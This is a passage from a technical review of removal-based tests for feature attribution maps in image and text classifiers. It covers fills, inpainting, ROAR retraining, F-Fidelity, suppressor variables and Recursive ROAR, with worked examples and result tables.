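Insertion rankings changed much less with the fill, but Picard and colleagues count this stability against insertion. Because insertion starts from pure fill, about 80% of its score accumulates while the images are still far from the training data. Deletion collects most of its score in early steps, while the images are still fairly close to that data. They think insertion favours whichever map makes the images resemble the training data fastest, almost regardless of the fill, which would explain why its rankings are stable.

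That explanation is plausible, but the experiment only shows where the score accumulates and doesn't establish why the rankings agree. On a vision transformer, insertion rankings did vary somewhat with the fill. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more consistent measure, but this didn't make rankings stable across ten fills either.

#### Inpainting and a fill made for the model

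Inpainting, which is used to keep images natural after a deletion, can restore the evidence that the tester meant to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and the attribution map correctly highlights the snow. The tester deletes the snow, and the inpainting model paints it back in from the rest of the scene. The prediction hardly changes, so a correct map gets a poor score. If the tester deleted the dog instead, the inpainting model could fill the gap with more snow and strengthen the prediction. Picard and colleagues show that two very different masks, one scattered at random and one more structured, can lead to almost the same reconstructed image, so the maps behind them would get similar deletion scores.

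They propose instead a fill made for each network. They start with an artificial image and adjust it until the features entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. If the features reach zero, only that layer's constant terms affect the output. They also hold the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for the dataset, so the image keeps some of the statistics of photographs. The resulting images differ greatly among the nine models they tried, which supports their view that no single fill is neutral for every network.

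This fill balanced removal and familiarity better than the others, and it leaves the original model untouched. But Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best image. The features are near zero when the fill covers the whole canvas, but it may not stay neutral when it covers half of a photograph. Picard and colleagues also did not test whether rankings based on the new fill are more accurate on a problem with a known answer.

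#### Deleting words

This choice also arises with text. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related language model, with ten seeds each on two datasets, and deleted 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They deleted the same words in five ways, so differences in accuracy came from the method of deletion.

The two best methods were replacing deleted words with the MASK token and blocking the model's attention to them. Cutting words out and closing the gap lowered RoBERTa's score on film-review sentences by up to 4.72 more points, and replacing words with zero vectors lowered BERT's score by up to 10.45 more points than MASK did. The text equivalent of inpainting, which averages predictions over plausible substitute words, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, probably because natural-looking substitutes add evidence of their own.

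### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the flatworm that a ResNet-50 classified as a crossword puzzle. The paper uses the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the fill rather than by what is missing. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides filters across a complete grid of pixels, so it can't accept an image with a hole. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a token that records its position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so the tester can drop a patch without replacing it.

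Jain and colleagues compared a ResNet with a transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When they blacked out a random half of each image, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons, while the transformer's stayed spread across the classes. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant patches first, which is hard to explain by lost evidence. With a quarter of the image gone, its new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones.

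Filling the patches with the mean colour or random colours gave similar results to blacking them out, and so did testing three other convolutional networks and a ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes. Blurring and very large patches reduced the bias, but people could still roughly make out what a completely blurred image showed. Transformers did better than the ResNet even when Jain and colleagues blacked out the pixels, although dropping the tokens worked best.

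The most useful experiment asked whether a removal test could recognise the right explanation. It used LIME, an attribution method that hides random sets of regions and fits a simple linear model to predict the network's output from which regions are visible. The weights of that linear model are the scores. Jain and colleagues deleted the top-ranked patches according to four maps:

- LIME's map for the network under test
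- its map for a network of the same architecture trained with another seed
- its map for the other architecture
- a random map

On the ResNet, all four maps changed the predictions at about the same rate. A test that can't distinguish a network's own explanation from a random one gives no information about faithfulness. On the transformer, the network's own map had the largest effect, followed by the map from another seed, and the other two had little effect. So the test detected something specific to the individual network as well as something common to its architecture.

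The ResNet result is harder to interpret because LIME also works by hiding regions. When Jain and colleagues varied the fill colour among eight options, the ResNet's LIME maps agreed with one another only slightly more than random maps did. The maps may therefore have been poor, the test may have failed to detect good ones, or both. When they retrained the ResNet with a random half of the patches missing, its own map scored best.

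The same retraining barely changed the transformer's response to missing patches. Jain and colleagues conclude that testers can use an original transformer without retraining it. This is the clearest answer so far to whether the original model can be tested fairly, but it doesn't help with convolutional networks. It also tests maps at the scale of whole patches, so it can't distinguish maps that differ only in finer detail.

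### Making altered inputs familiar

For other models, the obvious remedy is to include altered inputs in the training data. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training. They double each batch by adding an altered copy of every example, with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, so half of the enlarged batch is heavily masked text. Random masks take much less compute than masks based on an attribution method, which could require hundreds of extra passes through the model for each example.

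Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on altered text rose by up to 22.9 points. The choice of fill hardly mattered anymore. The only significant difference remaining was 2.23 points, between blocking attention and using zero vectors when 80% of the words were removed. This supports Hooker and colleagues' claim that a fill becomes uninformative only when the model has learned to treat it that way.

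Scores also changed a great deal. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best comprehensiveness found by random search fell from 55.78 to 31.62 points. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme when the input is unfamiliar, and they warn against preferring the ordinary model on the grounds that it seems easier to explain. The score may also have fallen because a model trained on inputs with only a twentieth of their words learned to use more of the available cues, so that losing any one set of words really does affect it less.

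The argument from social misalignment requires the new training to reduce the influence of the seed. Hase and colleagues don't isolate this effect, but their confidence intervals, which reflect variation across both training seeds and test examples, offer a hint. For comprehensiveness, the intervals are narrower after counterfactual training in 39 of 40 comparisons on the five datasets in their main results. Part of that narrowing may reflect lower scores. But on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the top score fell only slightly, from 87.95 to 86.18, while its margin shrank from 2.55 to 1.45.

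This approach tests the original model only if the developer uses counterfactual training from the beginning and deploys the result. Hase and colleagues claim this as an advantage over ROAR and over EVAL-X, which uses a separate model trained for evaluation. If a model is already in service, counterfactual training produces a different model to replace it, so their objection to those methods applies to their own.

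### Fine-tuning a copy

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a smaller change for models that already exist. A copy of the trained model is fine-tuned on inputs with up to a fraction β of their elements masked at random. The same copy can be used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each. The test must then mask no more of an input than the maximum used in fine-tuning.

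To do this, they delete only a random sample of the top-ranked elements. If an input has n elements and the tester treats the top s as the explanation, the number deleted is

min(α × s, β × n)

The defaults are α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, so the cap for an image with 1,024 pixels is about 102. If the explanation is the top 100 pixels, the test deletes 50 of them. If it is the top 512, half would be 256, but the cap reduces this to 102. The test repeats the draw 50 times and averages the drop in accuracy. A companion test deletes a capped sample of the lower-ranked elements, which should cause little or no drop if the map is good.

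#### A test with deliberately damaged maps

To get maps whose correct ranking they knew, Zheng and colleagues took maps from an established method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each with random noise. A good test should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. They compared four tests, using explanation sizes from 5% to 95% of the image. One of these, R-Fidelity, deletes a random sample in the same way but uses the original model without fine-tuning or the β cap.

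The table gives the rank correlation for the tests that delete top-ranked pixels from a ResNet's images. A value of −1 means a perfect ranking, and +1 means a completely reversed ranking.

| Maps and dataset | Ordinary fixed-model test | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
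| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every row. With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, the ordinary test and ROAR came close to ranking the maps backwards. But R-Fidelity, which doesn't change the original model, matched F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement seems to come from deleting a small random sample rather than from fine-tuning. Sampling may help because it deletes similar numbers of scattered pixels for every map, so the fill does roughly the same damage to each and affects the comparison less.

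The experiment assumes that noise makes a map worse, which is true only if the map was good to begin with. ROAR had already found several methods that did worse than random, and for maps from such methods, a reversed ranking would be correct. The results for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 partly address this concern. All four tests ranked the six versions correctly when they deleted low-ranked pixels instead, so the undamaged map did contain useful information. But detecting noise in one method's maps is probably easier than choosing between two methods that both work.

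The ordinary test was already nearly perfect for text. A small recurrent network for film-review sentences lost only 2.63 points of accuracy when 10% of the words were masked, compared with 31.42 points for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first measuring a model's accuracy under random masking and using the ordinary test if accuracy holds up, which is sensible advice and easy to follow. The ordinary test was not enough for their small vision transformer, whose accuracy fell from 50.25% to 39.87% with 10% of the pixels set to zero, so a transformer is not automatically safe to test this way if the tester blanks pixels instead of dropping tokens.

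#### How close is the copy?

F-Fidelity computes its scores on the fine-tuned copy, so strictly it doesn't test the original model. The copy starts from the original weights, which should make it a closer relative than a ROAR network trained from scratch. These are the accuracies on image and machine-fault data:

| Model and dataset | Original, intact inputs | Copy, intact inputs | Original, 10% masked | Copy, 10% masked |
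|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.23 | 73.10 | 41.81 | 72.97 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 50.25 | 46.91 | 39.87 | 47.30 |
| Convolutional network, boiler faults | 82.22 | 86.39 | 57.92 | 63.89 |

The ResNet's accuracy on intact images hardly changed, but the transformer lost more than three points and the boiler model gained more than four. Two models with similar accuracy can also rely on different evidence. Zheng and colleagues found that the copy's predictions matched the original's less often as β rose. They argue that random masking preserves the broad boundaries between classes and smooths the model's response to small changes. But a removal test measures the model's response to missing pixels, and the fine-tuning is meant to change that response. A good F-Fidelity score is therefore evidence about the original model only if the copy ranks features similarly.

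### Maps built to score well

If a removal score is a sound measure of explanation quality, one can search directly for the features that score best instead of relying on gradients or other heuristics. Hase and colleagues do this with Parallel Local Search, which runs ten searches side by side. Each search starts with a random set of words, tries nearby sets it hasn't tried before, and keeps a change if it improves the score. The researchers gave every method a similar amount of compute, typically 1,000 passes through the model for each explanation.

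These are the BoolQ results, in percentage points. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 20.78 | 9.05 | 16.80 | 12.20 |
| LIME | 2.15 | −1.56 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| Random search | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
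| Parallel Local Search | −1.17 | −3.52 | 72.78 | 47.80 |

Random search tries many random sets and keeps the best, yet it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across the five main datasets. Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. An established attribution method can therefore be far from the best available score.

Whether the highest-scoring set is a better explanation depends on what one wants explained. If importance means the effect of removal, a search computes it more accurately than a gradient does, and its higher score doesn't come from exploiting a flaw in the benchmark. Hase and colleagues accept this for models that have had counterfactual training. For ordinary models, a search can also find sets of words that happen to trigger an odd response to unfamiliar text.

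Counterfactual training doesn't solve every problem, however. On Evidence Inference, a dataset about the results of clinical trials, the best sets of words had a sufficiency of −20.76 for the ordinary model and −20.33 after counterfactual training. A negative value means that the model was more confident with only the selected words than with the full text. Such a set probably leaves out evidence that counted against the prediction. It produces the answer efficiently but doesn't fully explain how the model used the document.

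Schinagl and colleagues train their map-making network on the deletion and insertion scores themselves. They rank square regions instead of pixels, vary the grid from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28, shift it at random and penalise isolated peaks, to keep the network from exploiting fine pixel patterns that target weaknesses in the model's architecture. On a vision transformer, the method scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion. A few more optimisation steps on each test image improved these scores to 0.122 and 0.649, better than every other method in the comparison.

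Several checks suggest that the maps do more than exploit the training objective. They had the best results among four methods on ROAD, which uses a different fill. They also matched human outlines of objects fairly well, although a network may use evidence outside those outlines. For a more direct check, Schinagl and colleagues gave a classifier a known shortcut by fine-tuning it with a white circle in every training image of sunglasses. It then recognised all the sunglasses images that contained the circle. The map-making network, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted ordinary features of the class. After up to five steps of optimisation against the altered classifier, the maps in the paper's examples shifted to the circle. In this case, optimising the removal score led the maps to the evidence that the model was using.

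The transfer experiment by Schinagl and colleagues is less reassuring. They trained a network to make maps for one vision transformer, then used its maps to explain another that cuts images into smaller patches. The difference between insertion and deletion scores fell only from 0.715 to 0.650. They see this as a practical advantage and suggest, perhaps correctly, that accurate models tend to rely on similar evidence. But the transferred maps also beat a competing method that searches for the best map one image at a time, which scored 0.624 even though it worked with the correct model. A high score here could therefore come largely from locating the object well, with little that is specific to the model under test.

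## Does retraining measure what the model used or what the inputs contain?

A model retrained on altered inputs is tested on the kind of data it was trained on, but its accuracy depends on the information left after deletion, which can differ from the information the original model used. Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in the test or its purpose, partly because they use "importance" for three different quantities.

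### Three quantities

Reliance is a property of one trained model, f. It is the accuracy that f loses when a tester overwrites feature i:

reliance(f, i) = accuracy of f on X − accuracy of f on X′

Here X is the intact input and X′ is the same input with a fill value in place of feature i.

Information content, I(Xᵢ;Y), is a property of the data: what feature i reveals about the label on its own.

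The information left after deletion, I(X′;Y), is also a property of the data, but it covers everything that the deletion did not remove. It limits the accuracy of any model trained on the altered data, whatever the architecture. For two equally common classes, Fano's inequality gives the limit:

h(e) ≥ 1 − I(X′;Y), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If no information is left, h(e) must be 1, so the error rate e is 50%. If a full bit is left, the error rate can be zero. In the collection of bird photographs described earlier, the background alone carries 0.53 bits, so a model given only the background must have an error rate of at least 10%. A model that labels every bird over water a seabird has exactly that error rate, but a real network may do worse.

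A retraining test compares accuracy on X with accuracy on X′, so it tracks the information about Y that the deletion removed, I(X;Y) − I(X′;Y). This is the information that feature i adds to all the other features combined, which can be smaller or larger than the information feature i provides alone.

### Two copies of the label

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal the label y, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, so a correct attribution map gives all the credit to x₁.

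If a tester replaces x₁ with a constant, the original model's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Replacing x₂ changes nothing. The fixed-model test therefore correctly identifies x₁ as the input the model uses.

Retraining changes the result, because a new model can read the label from whichever of x₁ and x₂ remains and stay at 100% accuracy. The retraining test therefore gives the same score to the correct map and to a map that credits only x₂. It also doesn't measure how much information each input contains, since each carries a full bit but deleting either one doesn't lower accuracy.

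### An input that only cancels noise

Now suppose that

x₁ = z + n, x₂ = n, y = the sign of z

where z and n are independent standard normal variables. One can think of x₁ as a microphone that records a voice over a background hum, and x₂ as a second microphone that picks up only the hum. The model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals z, and is always right.

The second input alone contains no information about the label, because n is independent of z. But if a tester sets x₂ to zero, the model predicts the sign of z + n, which is wrong when n has the opposite sign to z and a larger magnitude. Each of these conditions holds half the time, independently of the other, so the model's accuracy falls to 75%.

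Retraining can't improve on this. The new model sees only z + n, and its best guess is also the sign of that sum.

The loss can also be measured in bits. The probability that y is positive given x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so knowing x₁ leaves an average uncertainty about y of 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits. x₁ alone therefore provides 0.28 bits of information about y, while the two inputs together provide one bit. Deleting x₂ loses 0.72 bits, even though x₂ alone provides none.

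| Example | Input deleted | Bits it carries alone | Bits left after deletion | Original model's accuracy (%) | Retrained model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Two copies | x₂ | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise-cancelling | x₁ | 0.28 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Noise-cancelling | x₂ | 0 | 0.28 | 75 | 75 |

In every row, the retrained accuracy depends on the bits left after deletion. Strictly, then, retraining doesn't measure what the model used or what each input contains. Its results can agree with what the model relied on, as in the noise-cancelling example, but they don't have to.

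### ROAR's artificial data

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data for which they thought the right ranking was known. Each example had 16 features:

x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10, y = 1 if z > 0

The variable z determines the label, η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is a little extra noise. The vectors a and d each hold 16 numbers, drawn at random once for the whole dataset, but the last 12 entries of a are zero. Hooker and colleagues called the first four features informative and fitted a linear model by least squares.

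They called a ranking that puts the other twelve features first the worst possible estimate of importance. When features were removed in this order, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, but the retrained model's accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. They concluded that the fixed-model test had wrongly scored a completely incorrect ranking as good, and that ROAR had shown that the ranking was wrong.

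But the original model does use the other twelve features. The shared noise is much stronger than the signal, so the model has to cancel it. If ε is independent for each feature, the best weights are proportional to

wᵢ = aᵢ − dᵢ (a·d) / (|d|² + 0.01)

where a·d is the sum of the products aᵢdᵢ and |d|² is the sum of the squares of d. For the twelve features, aᵢ is zero but the other term is not, except by coincidence. They say nothing about the label individually, and the model subtracts them to remove noise, as it does with the second microphone.

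For example, suppose every entry of d is 1 and the four nonzero entries of a are either (1, 1, 1, −1) or (1, 1, 1, 1). The table gives the calculated accuracies, in per cent, with zero as the fill.

| Nonzero entries of a | All 16 features | Twelve deleted, original model | Twelve deleted, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 84.8 | 57.7 | 83.3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 83.3 | 53.2 | 53.2 |

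With one negative entry, the pattern matches the published one. The original model's accuracy drops sharply because nothing cancels the noise any more. The retrained model recovers by subtracting the fourth feature from the other three, which cancels the noise without the twelve.

When the four entries are equal, all four informative features contain signal and shared noise in the same proportions, so no combination of them can separate the two. Accuracy after retraining then falls almost to chance before any informative feature is removed. ROAR's result for the supposedly useless features therefore depends on the random values drawn for a and d.

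The ranking that Hooker and colleagues called worst is poor in both versions, even as a description of reliance, because the four informative features have larger weights. But calling it the worst possible assumes that importance means information about the label. The early fall in the original model's accuracy looks misleading under that assumption, but it is a correct measurement if importance means reliance.

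Three of ROAR's four authors had already described this behaviour of linear models in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017). That paper used nearly the same data as the microphone example to show that the model's weights depend largely on the noise it has to cancel. Kindermans and colleagues argued that an explanation should show where the signal is, which can't be read from the weights alone. This helps explain ROAR's choice of ground truth.

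They also thought deep networks behave similarly. In the image classifier VGG16, they compared each neuron's weights with a direction learned from the data, and the learned direction captured more of the information in the neuron's input. If they are right, noise-cancelling inputs are common in real networks.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input such as x₂ a suppressor variable, which improves predictions without being predictive on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts blood pressure for age. In photographs, lighting or weather could be suppressor variables.

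Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, propose that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the label. They then derive what common methods do with a suppressor. Their data resemble the microphone example, but the noise in the two inputs has an adjustable correlation c. For a simple version of pixel flipping, which sets a feature's weight to zero, deleting the suppressor raises the squared error by

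α² c² s₁²

where s₁² is the variance of the noise in the informative feature and α is a scaling constant. The suppressor gets some credit whenever c is not zero. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the formulas give a rise of 0.25 for the suppressor and 1.02 for the informative feature. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and LIME credit the suppressor too.

Haufe and colleagues extend the criticism to removal tests in general, including ROAR and ROAD. Deleting a suppressor inevitably lowers performance, so a method that highlights the suppressor appears faithful. Retraining doesn't change this, as the microphone example shows.

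How much this distorts a comparison depends on the other features. In the microphone example, a map that ranks x₁ first still scores better on both kinds of test, because deleting x₁ reduces accuracy to 50%. The definitions differ only in how they treat the inputs after x₁. If a third input were noise unrelated to anything else, removal tests would rank the suppressor above it, while the association criterion would exclude both.

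The distortion can be larger. If the data also contained an exact copy of x₁, a retrained model could use either copy when the other was deleted, but it would have no substitute for x₂. Deleting x₂, the suppressor, would then reduce performance more than deleting any other single input.

#### Is association the right criterion?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) builds a benchmark on the same data-driven definition and finds that many popular methods do poorly on it. The benchmark treats crediting a suppressor as a mistake, but whether it is one depends on the question the attribution is meant to answer. If the second microphone broke and recorded silence, the model's accuracy would drop to 75%, and an engineer would want an attribution map to show that the model depends on that microphone.

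The definition also works poorly for features that predict the label only in combination. Suppose the label records whether two fair coin tosses match. Neither toss alone helps predict the label, so neither could count as important, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues call their definition tentative, restrict their analysis to linear data and leave feature interactions to future work.

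Haufe and colleagues question what it means to say that a model uses a feature. The microphone model outputs z, which is independent of x₂. If the hum gets louder, both microphones pick it up and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone alters x₂ and leaves x₁ alone, as a removal test does. Reliance therefore describes the effect of editing the recorded data, which can differ from the effect of changing the world that produced it.

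Some methods, such as Pattern, do give the suppressor a score of zero. Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in the microphone example. It needs the training data as well as the model, because the weights alone don't show whether the model is subtracting noise or combining separate pieces of evidence.

### What researchers take a retrained score to mean

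Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR as evidence about the original model. Consistent with that aim, they advise that before retraining, the tester mask any inputs the model is known to ignore, so that the new model can't start using them. In the two-copies example, this would hide x₂ from the start, and deleting x₁ would correctly lower accuracy to 50%. But the tester would need to know which inputs the model ignores, which is part of what an attribution map is supposed to show.

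Cai and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between model knowledge and data information. If N is the full set of features and S is the set that the map ranks highest, ROAR expects that

I(N without S; Y) ≈ 0

A trained model need not use every relevant feature, so even a correct map can fail to meet this expectation. Cai and colleagues therefore think ROAR tests whether a method finds all the features relevant to the task.

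That diagnosis is right, and the two-copies example is its simplest case. Their preferred alternative, keeping the top-ranked features and retraining, doesn't fully avoid the problem, because a new model would reach 100% with either x₁ or x₂ alone.

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) presents a method for generating realistic reference images for attribution methods to compare an input with. The paper makes a similar distinction without treating it as a defect. It describes the fixed-model area as a measure of the particular model, and ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method identifies key features in the dataset.

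Their results on handwritten digits suggest that the difference matters in practice. They scored ten combinations of attribution method and reference image. Integrated Gradients with their generated references came first on the fixed-model test, with an area of 1.263, but sixth after retraining, with 0.249 against a best score of 0.327. The fixed-model test inverted pixel values, which can draw new strokes, and each retrained classifier only had to tell two digits apart, so the gap between what the model relied on and what information remained may not be the only reason for the change in rank.

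Hama and colleagues found a sharper contrast in 16-feature data on electron collisions. In a fixed-model deletion test that used other real collisions as references, Integrated Gradients scored 10.6 and a random order scored −3.8, where higher is better. Under ROAR, the error rose in a nearly straight line as features were removed, so deleting a top-ranked feature raised the error about as much as deleting a lower-ranked one. The ROAR curves for their housing data were also nearly straight.

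Hama and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods may have failed to find the important features, or that combinations of other features can replace most of the deleted ones. The good fixed-model scores make replacement seem more likely, though they don't prove it. Hama and colleagues also point out that ROAR concerns which features matter to a model's accuracy, not to any specific prediction. A feature can push one prediction strongly up or down without making it more accurate.

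### The case for refitting in tabular data

Statisticians had a similar debate about tables of data, where the usual removal test shuffles one column among the rows. The unchanged model then makes predictions from the shuffled table, and the rise in error is the column's importance. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue against this practice. (This is Giles Hooker, not Sara Hooker of the ROAR paper.)

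Their objection is also about unfamiliar inputs. In a table with columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling produces rows with pregnant men as often as rows with pregnant women, so the model has to extrapolate.

They tested this with ten features whose true effects they had chosen. Features x₁ to x₅ each had a coefficient of 1, and x₉ had a coefficient of 1.2. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks appeared to rely on them more than on x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often more than on x₉. Linear models kept the right order because they extrapolate in a straight line and the true relationship was also linear.

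Hooker and Mentch recommend several alternatives, including fitting a new model after either deleting the column or shuffling it. In the microphone example, shuffling x₂ among the examples makes the original model subtract the wrong hum from each recording, and its accuracy falls to about 70%. A model refitted to the shuffled table learns to ignore x₂ and reaches 75%, so refitting removes the extra five points of loss that came from the fill.

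This is a good argument for refitting when the aim is to learn about the process that produced the data, which is how Hooker and Mentch judge success. It's weaker when the aim is to describe the fitted model, because a random forest can respond to a feature in unusual cases even if the true process does not.

Refitting doesn't recover the true coefficients either. If the features were normally distributed, dropping x₁ and refitting would raise the squared error only 1 − 0.9² = 19% as much as dropping x₃, because x₂ predicts most of the variation in x₁. Shuffling exaggerates the importance of correlated features in flexible models, while refitting measures only what each of them adds to the others.

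*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) takes a middle course by limiting how far shuffled values can move. It also reports success in finding the variables that matter in the process that generated the data.

### Which quantity suits which purpose?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. It compares two versions of the Shapley value, an attribution method that reveals features to the model one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. When filling in the features not yet revealed, the interventional version ignores any relationship between them and the revealed ones, while the observational version uses values that typically accompany the revealed ones.

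In the two-copies example, the interventional version gives all the credit to x₁, and the observational version splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. The interventional version edits features and keeps the model, as a fixed-model removal test does. The observational version resembles retraining because it uses the model's average output given the known features, which is what a new model would learn if trained to predict the original model's output from those features alone.

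Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The interventional version gives body mass index no credit because the model doesn't use it, while the observational version gives it credit because it correlates with features the model uses. This would be wrong as a description of the model's formula, but it could help detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its designers left out.

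Two further experiments support different choices. In one, Chen and colleagues used a model that predicted whether borrowers would default, and set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is almost true by definition, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score equals the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its average. The experiment still shows which ranking is useful to an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision.

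In the other, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, probably because it also credited relevant genes that the lasso had dropped.

A similar division works for removal tests:

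| Purpose | Most suitable quantity |
|---|---|
| Finding out whether a deployed model depends on a watermark or a faulty sensor | Reliance of that model |
| Telling an applicant which entries would change a model's decision | Reliance of that model |
| Deciding which measurements to stop collecting before training a new model | Information left after deletion |
| Finding individual genes associated with a disease | Information content of each gene |

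For debugging, testing the fixed model is more relevant than retraining, provided the values that replace the removed inputs don't dominate the result. Retraining can hide the fault the developer is looking for, such as dependence on a watermark, because the new model can learn to recognise the object instead.

Retraining is the natural choice for deciding what data to collect. A hospital considering dropping an expensive blood test wants to know how well a new model would do without it, which matters much more than whether the old model used the test.

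Some purposes require measuring more than reliance. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be removing differences related to sex from another feature. Reliance would be positive in both cases, so an auditor would also need to know how the attribute relates to the label and to the other features.

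The same difficulty arises in scientific discovery. In the autism research by Vidya and colleagues, for example, a brain region could score well because it helps a model cancel noise from other regions, even if the region itself does not differ between people with and without autism. Measuring each region's own association with the diagnosis would help to rule this out, but it would miss regions that are informative only in combination.

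## What do redundant inputs and negative scores do to the result?

A correct attribution map can fail a retraining test for two reasons. The input may contain redundant evidence, so the retrained model can use what remains after the deletion. Useful features may also have strongly negative scores, which put them at the bottom of the ranking, where they aren't deleted. Researchers have proposed fixes for both problems, but each fix also changes what the test measures.

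### Recomputing the scores after each deletion

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates redundancy with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model might rely on "great" alone, in which case a correct map would give that word the highest score. After the tester masks "great", "liked" still reveals the sentiment. But ROAR chooses all its later deletions from the same map, which need not rank "liked" above "movie".

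Their version, Recursive ROAR, updates the map as it goes:

1. Train a model and score every token in the training and test texts.
2. Replace the top 10% of tokens in each text with a placeholder.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Score the remaining tokens with the new model, and mask another 10% of the text.
5. Repeat until every token is masked.

Adding a third input of pure noise to the two-copies example makes the effect easy to calculate. The model reads the label from one copy and ignores the other two inputs, so a correct map can't rank the spare copy above the noise. After two deletions, ROAR has removed both copies only half the time, and average accuracy is 75%. Under Recursive ROAR, the model retrained after the first deletion has to use the spare copy. Its map ranks that copy first, and deleting it lowers accuracy to 50%. Deleting two inputs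 at random gives an average accuracy of 83%.

Madsen and colleagues also tested Recursive ROAR on ROAR's artificial data with 16 features, using a linear model's weights as the scores. It produced the same curve as deleting the four informative features first, while ordinary ROAR did worse. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one small linear problem and relies on ROAR's assumption that only features carrying the label count as important.

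Recomputing also weakens the link to the first model. In the three-input example, suppose a method wrongly credits the spare copy in the first model and then correctly explains the second. Accuracy is again 100% after one deletion and 50% after two, so the method gets a perfect result despite being wrong about the first model, which is the one it was meant to explain. When each step deletes 10% of the inputs, the first model's scores determine only the first tenth of the deletions. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates attribution for an architecture, not for a particular trained model.

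### Results on text

The experiments used two models, an LSTM (a recurrent network) with an attention layer and RoBERTa, on eight datasets covering film reviews, hospital records, inference between sentences, and artificial question-answering tasks called bAbI. The attribution methods were the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and, for the LSTM only, the attention weights. Each result is the average of five training runs.

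To summarise a curve, they use the relative area between curves, or RACU:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance with everything masked)

For example, suppose accuracy is 90%, 70% and 50% when none, half and all of the words are masked at random, and 90%, 55% and 50% when an attribution method chooses the words. The area between the two curves is 7.5, and the area between the random curve and the 50% line is 20, so RACU is 7.5/20, or 37.5%. A RACU of zero means the method is no better than random, and a negative value means it is worse.

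| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
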